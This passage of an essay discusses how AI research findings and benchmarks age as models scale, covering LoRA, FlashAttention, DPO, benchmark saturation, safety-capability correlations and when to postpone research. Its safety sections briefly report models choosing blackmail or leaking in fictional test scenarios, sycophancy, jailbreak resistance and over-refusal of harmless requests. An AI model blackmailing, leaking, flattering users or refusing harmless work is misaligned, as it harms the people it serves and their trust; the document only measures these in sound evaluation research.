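where h₁ to hₙ represent the source words and the weights add up to one. Their best model scored 28.5 on BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human one. Moses scored 33.3, so anyone who chose by that number would have stayed with the statistical method. Attention became far more valuable in 2017, when the transformer's designers kept it and removed the part of the network that read words one at a time. A GPU could then process all the words of a training text at once, which made much larger training runs practical.

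In 2021, Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method for adapting an existing model to a new task without changing the model's own parameters. LoRA places the product of two thin matrices, of sizes d × r and r × d, alongside a d × d parameter matrix and trains only the thin matrices. This cuts the number of trainable parameters from d² to 2dr, a factor of d/(2r). With r = 4, the factor is 96 for a small model with d = 768 and 1,536 for GPT-3, with d = 12,288, so the method saves more as models get wider. The research was only partly small-scale, because the tests ranged from a model with 125 million parameters up to GPT-3, which few university groups could have adapted.

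Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention in 2022, having trained models such as GPT-2 on one machine with eight GPUs. Attention compares every token with every other, so a text of N tokens needs a table of N² scores. Existing programs wrote this table to the GPU's main memory and read it back, which took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks that fit into a small, fast memory on the chip, and gets the same answer without storing the whole table. The table grows from a million entries at 1,000 tokens to ten billion at 100,000, so the method became more useful as developers moved to longer texts.

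Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023, trains a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. The usual method first trained a second model to predict people's preferences, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. Rafailov and colleagues proved that a single formula could replace both steps:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

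Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The original experiments used models with up to 6 billion parameters. DPO keeps two models in memory where the older method could need four, so it saves more memory as models grow. In 2024 Meta used it for a model with 405 billion parameters. DPO's future is less certain than that of the other three, because reasoning models learn mainly from rewards for new attempts, while DPO in its original form learns from stored pairs of answers.

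These cases are good evidence that work on one or a few machines can matter at the largest scale, but poor evidence for Brooks's argument for built-in knowledge, because none of the four methods contains any grammar or other knowledge of a subject. All four meet Sutton's criterion, since three reduce the computing resources needed as size grows and the fourth lets a network use more hardware. They are also famous successes picked in hindsight, as Sutton's examples were, and nobody has counted the methods from small-scale research in the same years that disappeared.

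### Do insights outlast artefacts?

Researchers without much computation are often advised to aim for insights. *Artifacts vs Insights* (Stevens, 2024) defines artefacts as things such as datasets, models and code, and insights as lessons that later researchers apply to their own work. One paper can contain both. The RoBERTa paper, for example, introduced a language model and also showed that training for longer improves results. Stevens thinks most artefacts are "a flash in the pan" and insights last longer, but offers no data and lists several artefacts that mattered for a very long time, including the ImageNet photographs.

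FlashAttention fits the claim that insights outlast the systems built on them. The second version of the code used only about a third of the capacity of Nvidia's H100 chip, so Dao and others wrote a new version in 2024. The lesson that moving data can take longer than arithmetic still held. Statistical translation gives evidence on both sides. Google's phrase tables are no longer used, but the steady improvement from each doubling of data appeared again in neural language models. However, "syntax improves translation" was also an insight supported by good experiments, and it stopped being true once there was enough data.

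So an insight can fail when the conditions it depends on change, even if nobody made a mistake. Insights are more likely than artefacts to become outdated, and less likely to be absorbed. The risk is greatest for insights about how AI models behave, because the models change quickly.

### New papers about old models

This problem has grown in medical research. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records on language models from the PubMed database. Where they could, they measured the time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. The median was 21 months for randomised trials, usually the strongest evidence in medicine, and three months for preprints (papers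 posted before peer review). Half of the trials that named a model didn't specify which version they tested.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials. About 62% of the randomised trials had tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs. This argument is weaker than it looks, because only 22 trials tested families still in development, and a slow trial gives a developer more time to abandon the model. Their suggestion that trials should treat the model as a replaceable part makes sense under either explanation.

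The pattern extends beyond medicine. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers, mostly on medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning, and placed the models they tested on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the day of publication, the best model in the median paper was 14.8 points behind the leading one, nearly twice the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Some of this gap already existed when the researchers ran their tests, but how much is uncertain because fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. The gap has been growing by about four points a year. Roughly half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

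Some of a study's conclusions can still hold after the AI model it used is outdated. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) expects scores, rankings and statements about what AI cannot do to age fastest. Findings about people, such as whether students trust a chatbot, should last longer, and patterns of error should fall in between. The proposal is plausible, but Iacono has not tested it. The paper also audits 40 hand-picked papers and reports, and the newest model in each was typically 281 days old at publication.

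### Inverse scaling, and why trends last longer than scores

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that looked for lasting weaknesses in language models by inviting tasks on which they get worse as they get larger. The organisers received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. One winning task required models to copy sentences exactly, including spelling mistakes, which larger models more often corrected. Another inserted "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions. The organisers also tested the entries on models that contestants couldn't use, and most of the trends held across several model families.

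Many of these trends reversed almost at once. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) appeared seven months before the contest's own paper. It tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As models grew, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, and rose throughout on one. It still fell steadily on the other four, but adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline.

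Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier one that distracts the model. In their account, a small model guesses on the negated questions, a medium one ignores the "not" and does worse than guessing, and a large enough one accounts for it. They didn't test this explanation. Even the largest version of PaLM was still close to chance on the negated questions, so a reversal didn't mean that it had solved the task. The contest also produced the opposite case, in which models got better at ignoring instructions planted in a text as they grew, and then got worse.

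Contrary to what Stevens would predict, the contest's datasets remained useful while its insight mostly failed. Wei, Kim and colleagues needed the datasets to find the reversals, but the claim that larger models do worse on these tasks mostly did not hold.

Even so, a trend across generations of models usually tells later readers more than a single score. Suppose one paper reports that the best current model gets 20% of contracts wrong. That score will be outdated when the next model is released, and it can't be used to predict how that model will do. A second paper reports error rates of 40%, 28% and 20% for three successive generations, a fall of about 30% each time, and so predicts about 14% for the next. The next model's actual error rate will test that prediction and add a fourth data point.

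*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) used this kind of design, comparing leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025. Such a comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of new training methods, but researchers may not need to separate them to predict how the next model will do. The inverse-scaling results show that it is risky to extend a trend too far, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling laws fitted to small models unreliable. Extending a trend is safer when researchers know its cause, because they can check whether that cause is still present in a new model.

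If researchers save their questions and code, adding a new model to keep a trend up to date may take only an afternoon, but few do this. In Iacono's collection, 35 of the 40 papers and reports had tested a model that had a successor by publication, and only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer one.

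## The case for work that stronger models make more valuable

Keeping a trend up to date is unusual among research tasks because every new model makes the result more useful. Some researchers argue that people should look for more work like this instead of racing to finish before the next model release.

### Substitutes and complements

Let m be the capability of the best general model available, and let V(m) be the difference a project makes when people already have that model:

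V(m) = (what people achieve with the model and the project) − (what they achieve with the model alone)

A project is a substitute for better models if its value V falls as model capability m rises, and a complement if V rises. The terms come from economics, where tea is a substitute for coffee and coffee filters are a complement to it.

Suppose a team builds a scaffold that helps a model find risky clauses in contracts. On a test of 1,000 clauses, the first model makes 200 mistakes alone and 120 with the scaffold. The next model makes 80 alone and 60 with the scaffold, and the one after that makes 20 either way. V falls from 80 avoided mistakes to 20 and then to none, so the scaffold is a substitute. The team could easily miss this, because its results with the scaffold improve with every model. To notice it, the team also has to run each model without the scaffold, which is the idea behind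 the model-swap test.

Suppose another team builds a program that reliably checks whether a proposed change to a chip design is correct. A model proposes 100 changes. Each correct change saves $1,000, and each incorrect one costs $9,000 if the engineers use it. Without the checker, the engineers do best to ignore the model until more than 90% of its proposals are correct.

| Correct proposals | Value without the checker | Value with the checker | V |
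|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 90% | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 99% | $90,000 | $99,000 | $9,000 |

Improvements in the model make the checker more valuable until the engineers can trust the model unchecked, and less valuable after that. If a mistake cost $999,000, the turning point would be 99.9% accuracy, so a checker stays valuable for longer where mistakes are expensive. But if the model can write an equally good checker in an afternoon, the team's version adds little at any error rate.

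### Yao's argument for choosing problems

Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (April 2025) is a well-known argument for moving towards work that stronger models make more valuable. Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, thought that AI researchers had found a general recipe, which was to train a very large model on text and then use reinforcement learning to improve how it reasons and acts.

Reinforcement learning needs an algorithm, an environment to practise in, and priors, or what the system knows before it starts. Yao recalls that researchers spent decades on algorithms. OpenAI then tried to turn the internet and the computer into practice environments, but its systems never came close to browsing the web, and what they learned in one domain didn't carry over to another. Training on text supplied the missing priors. Yao's own agent for text-based adventure games, built on a pre-trained language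 model, had also failed to generalise. It needed millions of steps to improve at one game and was no better at the next. He thinks agents began to generalise once they could reason in words before acting, for example by working out that a dungeon is dangerous and they should look for a weapon.

With such a recipe, a new method for one task might improve results by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without being designed for that task. Yao's figures are only illustrative, but he concludes that the "general recipe would just crush your incremental methods". He wants researchers to question how they test models instead of writing harder exams, which models solve sooner and sooner.

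For example, most tests give a model a task and leave it alone until it finishes, but a customer-service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Most tests also treat their tasks as independent, whereas a software engineer gets better at fixing a company's code by working on it. A test with a long series of related tasks would reward memory, which the usual tests hardly measure. Yao has a stake in this advice, because he helped create τ-bench, which tests agents in conversation with a simulated user.

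Yao's own figures also show a drawback for people who need recognition. The paper that introduced the transformer had over 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation contest it used as its main test had about 1,300. Yao expects evaluation to matter more from now on, but universities may still not reward it. He also expects researchers to apply the recipe to each new test, so each test will be useful for a limited time.

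### Why particular kinds of work might gain

Research on evaluation gains from scaling because developers train models towards whatever they can measure. As training improves, good measures become more valuable and bad ones do more harm. For example, in one question from BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, so scores can rise with reasoning ability even if bias stays the same.

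*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used rank correlation to compare how the benchmarks ordered them. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new model, so a better test of bias would fill a gap.

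Research on supervising models becomes more valuable when models do work that people can't easily check. A reviewer can read ten lines of code, but not 100,000 lines that an agent wrote overnight. Scalable oversight is research on how people can reliably supervise models that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. Researchers often test oversight methods on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), experts get about 65% of the questions right, and non-experts with web access get about 34%. If non-experts do much better with help from a model they can't trust, the researchers have found a way to get reliable answers out of it.

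Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) list two objections to this research in *Safetywashing*, though they distrust all such verbal arguments. One is that developers will need better supervision to train superhuman models anyway, so the research is just a later stage of ordinary AI development. The other is that different tools, such as lie detectors for AI, could replace it. If developers do need better supervision, stronger models still make the research more valuable, but a company with more computation may overtake a small group working on it.

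As in the chip example, checking tools gain because better models give them more correct results to approve. The safest are those that apply fixed rules, such as programs that verify mathematical proofs. Tools that rely on judgement are more at risk of being overtaken, because general models also improve at judging. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this with R-Judge, a set of 571 records of agents' actions that a model must label safe or unsafe. Models' overall performance on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam. But the correlation was only 0.16 for recognising harmless records, so the more capable models were mainly catching more of the unsafe ones. General models therefore look more likely to overtake a tool for flagging dangerous actions than one for reducing false alarms, though this evidence comes from only 20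 models from 2024 and 2025.

R-Judge's official score would not have shown this difference. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues could score.

Scarce data becomes more valuable as models improve, provided the models can't supply it themselves. A stronger model may find more in a set of patient records, but it can't deduce what happened to patients whom nobody followed up. Collecting data that demonstrates a human skill is riskier. For example, the practice environments that Patel describes would lose their value if models learned on the job. This distinction between records of the world and demonstrations of skill is plausible, but it is based on argument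 rather than measurement.

As models answer precise questions more easily, more of the remaining work lies in formulating those questions, so turning a vague concern into a precise question becomes more valuable. Socher (2026) similarly argues in *Before superintelligent AI can solve major problems* that people must agree on what it means to solve a problem before they can encode that for an AI system.

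The choice of formula alone can decide whether a project is about something that scaling improves. Suppose the concern is that a model should know how far to trust its own answers. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model always states the same confidence c and is right with probability p,

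Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. When p is above one half, the second term shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time but reports 85% confidence is off by ten points but gets a better score, about 0.06.

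Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score ranked chat models almost exactly by accuracy, with a correlation of 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone. Using the Brier score to compare models' calibration would mostly have measured accuracy, which was improving anyway.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the working life of benchmarks

Benchmarks soon become too easy as models improve, which complicates the case that evaluation is a complement to stronger models. Epoch AI explains that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because models were quickly reaching near-perfect scores on existing tests. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed to its 2,500 questions. According to Scale Labs, they competed for $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

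When Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced the exam in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best models answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 74.2%. The journal version of the 2025 paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), was published in Nature about halfway between those dates.

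Part of that rise comes from letting models use tools such as web search, which the early ones didn't have. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% on *Humanity's Last Exam* without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a web version of its model card. Tools added about eight points for that model, so most of the rise must have another cause.

A high score doesn't by itself make a benchmark useless. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models and they are close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. They measure this with the index

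S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is close to 1 when that difference is small compared with SE. To keep very large tests from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE from the square root of the number of questions, so 2,500 questions count as 50.

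Anthropic's table lists scores for four models on Humanity's Last Exam, from 57.2% to 74.2%. Using the lowest score in place of s₅ gives an R of about 1.8 and an S of about 0.04, far below the 0.7 that Akhtar and colleagues treat as high saturation. The five best models from all companies may be closer together, but the exam could still separate these four after 22 months.

Many other benchmarks had stopped separating the best models. Of the 60 that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, including 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those older than five years. So a team that spends a year building a benchmark should allow for a good chance that this will happen within two years of release.

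Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that make benchmarks last. Tests written by experts held up better than others of similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to settle the matter. Larger tests were less saturated. This is partly built into the index, since more questions mean a smaller SE and so a lower S, but making a test larger is still useful because it can then detect smaller differences.

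When a benchmark saturates, its ranking of the best models stops being informative and any claim that models can't do the task is outdated, but its questions often remain useful. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* converts older tests, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, into a common format for testing agents. A solved test can also show that a cheaper or modified model has lost an ability. The scores of human experts and non-experts also remain valid for comparison, since they don't depend on any model.

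Code and records of results can stay useful after the original question stops mattering. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) builds on data and code that Ren and colleagues released about two years earlier. Desai and colleagues published every model's answer to every question, so someone designing a new benchmark can run it on a few of the same models and compare the results to check whether it measures anything new.

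Some of this work needs upkeep because answers to public questions spread online. For the version of Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Anthropic therefore blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model look for copied answers. Akhtar and colleagues recommend planning from the start for a test to become less useful, by replacing questions regularly and deciding when to revise or retire it. That favours spending more on a process for producing new questions and less on one fixed set.

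### How "Safetywashing" tested AI safety benchmarks

Ren and colleagues applied Sutton's argument to AI safety in 2024. They argued that safety researchers should leave alone the problems that scaling will fix, and that measuring is a better way to identify those problems than arguing about them. They also worried about "safetywashing", in which a company presents a more capable model as a safer one.

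They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, such as MMLU and school arithmetic, and put all the tests on a common scale. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of the tests along which the models differed most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one test, and each w is the weight of that test. This one number, the capability score, captured 70.8% of the variation in the results. The last step was to calculate the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with the benchmarks arranged so that a higher benchmark score always meant a safer model.

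| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
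| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low, and around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Verbal arguments had been a poor guide to which ones would. People used much the same reasoning to defend research on jailbreaks and research on whether small changes to a text fool a model, but older tests of the second mostly followed capability, while resistance to jailbreaks did not.

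### When to leave a problem to scaling

A high correlation means that the more capable models in the sample tended to score better. This is a good reason for a researcher who only wants to raise that score to work on something else, but it is weaker evidence that the underlying problem will go away.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the improvement. If five increasingly capable models fail on 40%, 39%, 38%, 37% and 36% of questions, the correlation is 100%, even though scaling has barely reduced the failures. Replying to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the study, a reader called nostalgebraist suggested also reporting how much scores vary across models, or using the slope alone. The co-author adamk agreed that variance matters, because where scores hardly differ between models, even a safety technique with a modest effect can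 stand out.

Safety research can also produce the correlation. Another reader, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, so their developers may have had more safety research to draw on. If everyone stopped that research because the correlation was high, the correlation might disappear. In reply, adamk agreed that correlations don't show causation and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

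A benchmark may also measure something other than the problem people care about. A model's own GPQA score measures what it knows, while an oversight experiment measures how reliably someone who knows less can use its answers. A model that knows more may be harder to supervise, so the correlations in the GPQA and QuALITY results can't show that many oversight methods are repackaged work on capabilities, as Ren and colleagues conclude.

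A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test that ranked models at random would have one too. Correlations from small samples are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures on seven models, but it was 0.02 on 18. Ren and colleagues' strongest results are probably too large to be explained by sample size, but when they measure a correlation of −31.4% on 26 models, the true correlation could easily be zero.

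Newer work supports the claim that some safety problems don't shrink with scale, though the pattern is less consistent than in 2024. Desai and colleagues found that several kinds of safety benchmark, including those for ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks of the same kind. Tests of refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones) were exceptions. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so researchers still have a trade-off to improve. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose to use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety.

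Wang and colleagues also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation with capability was −0.44 on 21 models and −0.16 on a larger set of 40, so its true size is uncertain, but more capable models didn't tend to behave better in either set. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%. Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability and found that a model's developer still explained about a third of the variation in rank on this test, and more than half on a test of resistance to jailbreaks. This doesn't prove that safety work caused the differences, but developers' choices seem to matter for these problems, and added capability doesn't seem to be a substitute for those choices.

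Ren and colleagues hope that researchers will find training methods that improve safety along with capability. A high correlation between the two can therefore be a sign that such a method worked. Researchers could then move on to another problem, but developers would have to keep using the method.

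## The case for waiting and the case for starting now

Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers not to work on problems that scaling will fix. A less drastic option is to postpone a project until better AI makes it quicker. This usually saves work. It may also produce the result sooner, depending mostly on whether the project can adopt better tools after it has started.

### The wait calculation

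A wait calculation works out whether starting later with better tools finishes a task sooner. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and three other astronomers at the University of Arizona made one for computer simulations in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, a researcher with a fixed budget and a long enough calculation would finish sooner by waiting for a while and then buying a faster computer.

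Suppose a task would take W months with today's tools, and tools get faster by a factor of e (about 2.72) every c months. The number c is about 1.44 times the doubling time. After a wait of s months the task takes W × e^(−s/c) months, so the researcher finishes in month

T = s + W × e^(−s/c)

One more month of waiting moves the start back by a month, but shortens the work by about (W/c) × e^(−s/c) months. Waiting helps as long as this saving is more than a month, which makes the best wait

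s = c × ln(W/c)

The work then takes c months, however long the task originally was. If W is less than c, the formula gives a negative wait, so the researcher should start at once.

With an 18-month doubling time, c is about 26 months. Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a calculation that would take 41.2 months on a current machine. The best plan is to wait a year before starting, which brings the result forward by a little over three months. Waiting can also save a lot of computing even when it saves no time. A 40-month calculation ends at about the same date whether it starts now or in 25 months, but the later start needs only 15 months of computing.

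A project therefore has to last more than 1.44 doubling times before waiting can produce the result sooner. For a nine-month paper, research speed would have to double in less than 6.2 months. The threshold is 25 months for a three-year grant and 42 months for a five-year doctorate. The calculation therefore favours delay most for the doctorate, although a doctoral student also has the most to learn by starting.

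Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. If growth continues at 1.4% a year, the travellers should leave in about 635 years, and the journey will then take 145 years, according to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). A later and faster ship would overtake anyone who left much earlier. Kennedy (2013) states the underlying assumption that the voyagers' technology stays the same once they have left.

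### Changing tools during the project

That assumption holds for a spaceship and for a computer that nobody can afford to replace, but it fails for much research with AI. Ethan Mollick, an academic at Wharton, popularized the wait calculation in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, published in One Useful Thing, and a reader replied that a project under way can switch to each new model. The team keeps its data, its tests and its understanding of the problem when it switches.

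If a team always uses the latest tools, its speed at month t is e^(t/c) times today's speed. Adding up the work from the start in month s gives a different finishing date:

T = c × ln(W/c + e^(s/c))

This always increases with s, so a project that can switch tools finishes soonest if it starts now.

If research speed doubles every seven months, c is 10.1, and the best wait is 8.7 months for a project that would need 24 months with today's tools and can't switch tools.

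| Plan | Finished in month | Months of work |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, keep today's tools | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Wait 8.7 months, then keep the tools of that date | 18.8 | 10.1 |
| Start now, switch to better tools throughout | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Wait 8.7 months, then switch to better tools throughout | 15.7 | 7.0 |

Waiting saves labour, but it delays the result unless early work is locked to old tools. For the team that can switch tools, the first month of waiting delays the result by about nine days and saves about three weeks of work. Waiting the full 8.7 months delays it by three and a half months and saves more than five months of work. That may be worthwhile if the team has something else useful to do in the meantime.

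The seven-month doubling time is an assumption about how fast a team gets through its work, and a model's scores could improve a great deal without doubling that speed. If speed doubled only every two years, even a team that had to keep the tools it started with should start the 24-month project at once. If progress stopped tomorrow, a team that waited 8.7 months would finish in month 32.7 instead of month 24.

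Many projects fall somewhere between the spaceship and the team that switches freely. A clinical trial that tests one version of a chatbot can't replace it halfway without changing what the trial measures. A group that has labelled thousands of documents by hand can't recover those hours once a model can label them. Switching also takes time. OpenAI released five successors to GPT-5.2 within nine months, so a team that needed two weeks to move its work to each one would have spent ten weeks moving. It might do better to skip most releases, which would make its situation more like the spaceship's.

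### Postponing the engineering

The case for waiting is more persuasive when it applies to only part of a researcher's work. A comment headed *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests that an AI safety researcher planning a large programming project should write a detailed proposal, work on other things, and let AI agents carry out the proposal later. In its example, someone finishes ten small projects in six months and the large project in two more, instead of spending seven months on the large project alone.

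Those figures require tools to become 3.5 times as fast in six months, which is a doubling every 3.3 months. If speed doubled every seven months instead, and the big project always used the latest tools, it would take 3.3 months after the wait. More importantly, if AI speeds up the small projects just as much, doing them before the big one doesn't change when all the projects are finished, because the same total work is done with the same improving tools.

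The order of projects matters when AI speeds up some work more than the rest. Suppose the small projects consist mainly of thinking and take six months regardless of the tools. A researcher who does them first finishes everything in 9.3 months, while one who starts with the big programming project spends 5.3 months on it and another six on the rest, for a total of 11.3. So it makes sense to start with the work that AI will speed up least. For several years that meant postponing the programming, since coding tools improved faster than AI's ability to choose good research questions. That advice is less certain now that AI also solves open problems in mathematics and physics.

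The case for waiting is stronger when findings depend on particular models. Suppose a group spends most of a year building a platform where volunteers attack current chatbots, to study which defences work. By the time it publishes, the chatbots will be out of date. A group that starts two years later could build the platform in a fraction of the time, and its findings would apply to the models people are using by then. The first group needs a reason to want an answer about today's chatbots, such as a security hole that attackers could exploit now or a law that is about to pass.

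Mollick reached a similar view by looking back at two of his own projects, writing of both that "we could have waited". He and the game designer Justin Gary had made a board game that led teams through the process of inventing products, and they were discussing an improved version when GPT-4 came out. Mollick then wrote a prompt that had GPT-4 go through the process without the players and return a few dozen ideas within minutes. He had also spent years helping to build specialized software for business simulations, and prompts could now do much of what it did.

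But he adds that he could not have written the instructions without his years of making games by hand. If he had waited, he would have had the better model but less idea of what to ask it for. He also points out that people may want to do something even when a machine will do it better, as they still play chess, and that someone who expects AI to do everything eventually may never start anything.

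Mollick's examples show why the usual version of the calculation is too simple. It treats a project as a fixed amount of work, but he lost very little from the work being slow. Instead, the improved board game no longer seemed worth making. The examples don't show that he should have waited, because no one could be sure at the time what GPT-4 would do.

### Leaving questions to later AI

Some researchers apply the argument to whole areas of a field. In *Which questions can't we punt?* (2026), Lizka Vaintrob and colleagues at the research group Forethought consider AI strategy, the study of how people should handle the arrival of very capable AI. The area has more open questions than people to work on them. Vaintrob and colleagues expect AI to eventually increase the world's capacity for such work a hundredfold. An answer that nobody needs before then would be lost among the much larger volume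 of work that follows, and the researcher who produced it could have been working on something more urgent.

Their rule is to ask which decisions people will face before that point, and what they need to know to decide well. A researcher should assume that a question about a later stage, such as how to divide up distant galaxies, can wait unless there is a definite reason to work on it now. They guess that the hundredfold increase is about five years off, though it could be as little as one and a half or as much as fifteen.

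The rule separates questions within a topic more than it separates one topic from another. In law, designing a legal system for people and superintelligent agents to share can wait, but work on rules for the weaker systems that will come first needs to start now. In AI welfare, Vaintrob and colleagues would postpone the details of how companies should respond when a model reports on its own state. They would start now on the questions of when AI systems might deserve moral consideration and which early choices will be hard to reverse.

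They make several exceptions:

- It is often worth finding out whether a problem will arise early, even if solving it can wait.
- Work that makes AI useful for strategy sooner brings forward the help that everyone is waiting for.
- Better basic concepts may be needed for longer, because AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can devise good new ones.
- Even a question that can wait deserves a quick first answer, in case the judgement that it can wait is wrong.

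The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this case for postponing is sound but much weaker than it looks. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do over a hundred times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it will do hardly any, working on the question now is worth about half as much as it would be without AI. But one topic is often more than twice as valuable as another for a particular person, so the question may still be their best option. If the chance that AI will do that much work is 90%, the value falls to about a tenth.

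Ord also works out how a whole field should divide its effort. He assumes that an extra hour on a topic is worth less the more hours people have already spent on it. If V is the topic's importance, x is the hours spent so far and p is the chance that later AI work makes today's unnecessary, an extra hour is worth

(1 − p) × V / x

The field does best when an extra hour is worth the same on every topic, so the hours spent on a topic, x, should be proportional to (1 − p) × V, where p is the chance that the topic is overtaken and V is its importance. A topic with a 50% chance of being overtaken should get half as many hours as an equally important one with no such risk. A topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as many, which is considerably more than a quick first guess would suggest.

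Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that AI will do the work in time. The people who need the analysis may lack access to the best systems, or may need the analysis early because ideas take time to spread. AI could also become excellent at engineering but remain mediocre at philosophy.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led a discussion with Vaintrob on which questions matter, accepted the arithmetic but thought that confidence above 90% is often reasonable. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. He added that anyone who works on a postponable question is betting on a future in which AI help doesn't arrive and should plan the work for that future, though it might be more valuable to work on making the help arrive.

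The two men disagree about one number, p, which seems unlikely to be the same for every question. Cotton-Barratt's confidence looks justified for a problem with a precise answer that nobody needs for ten years, but too high for a question on which a government has to persuade its voters first. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?*, written after the discussion that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt led, makes a distinction that neither man's calculation includes, between questions that AI can answer well and safely and questions that people ought to answer themselves. If a community should decide for itself how it wants to live, the prospect of a better model in five years is no reason to leave that decision to AI.

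### Early work that multiplies later work

The argument for postponing assumes that human and AI work add up, so that a small human contribution disappears in a large total. Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, compares this with a different picture, in which people increasingly direct AI researchers and judge their results. The better the people understand the subject, the more they get out of the AI. If H is what people contribute and A is what AI contributes, in suitable units, the two models are

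additive: result = H + A

multiplicative: result = H × A

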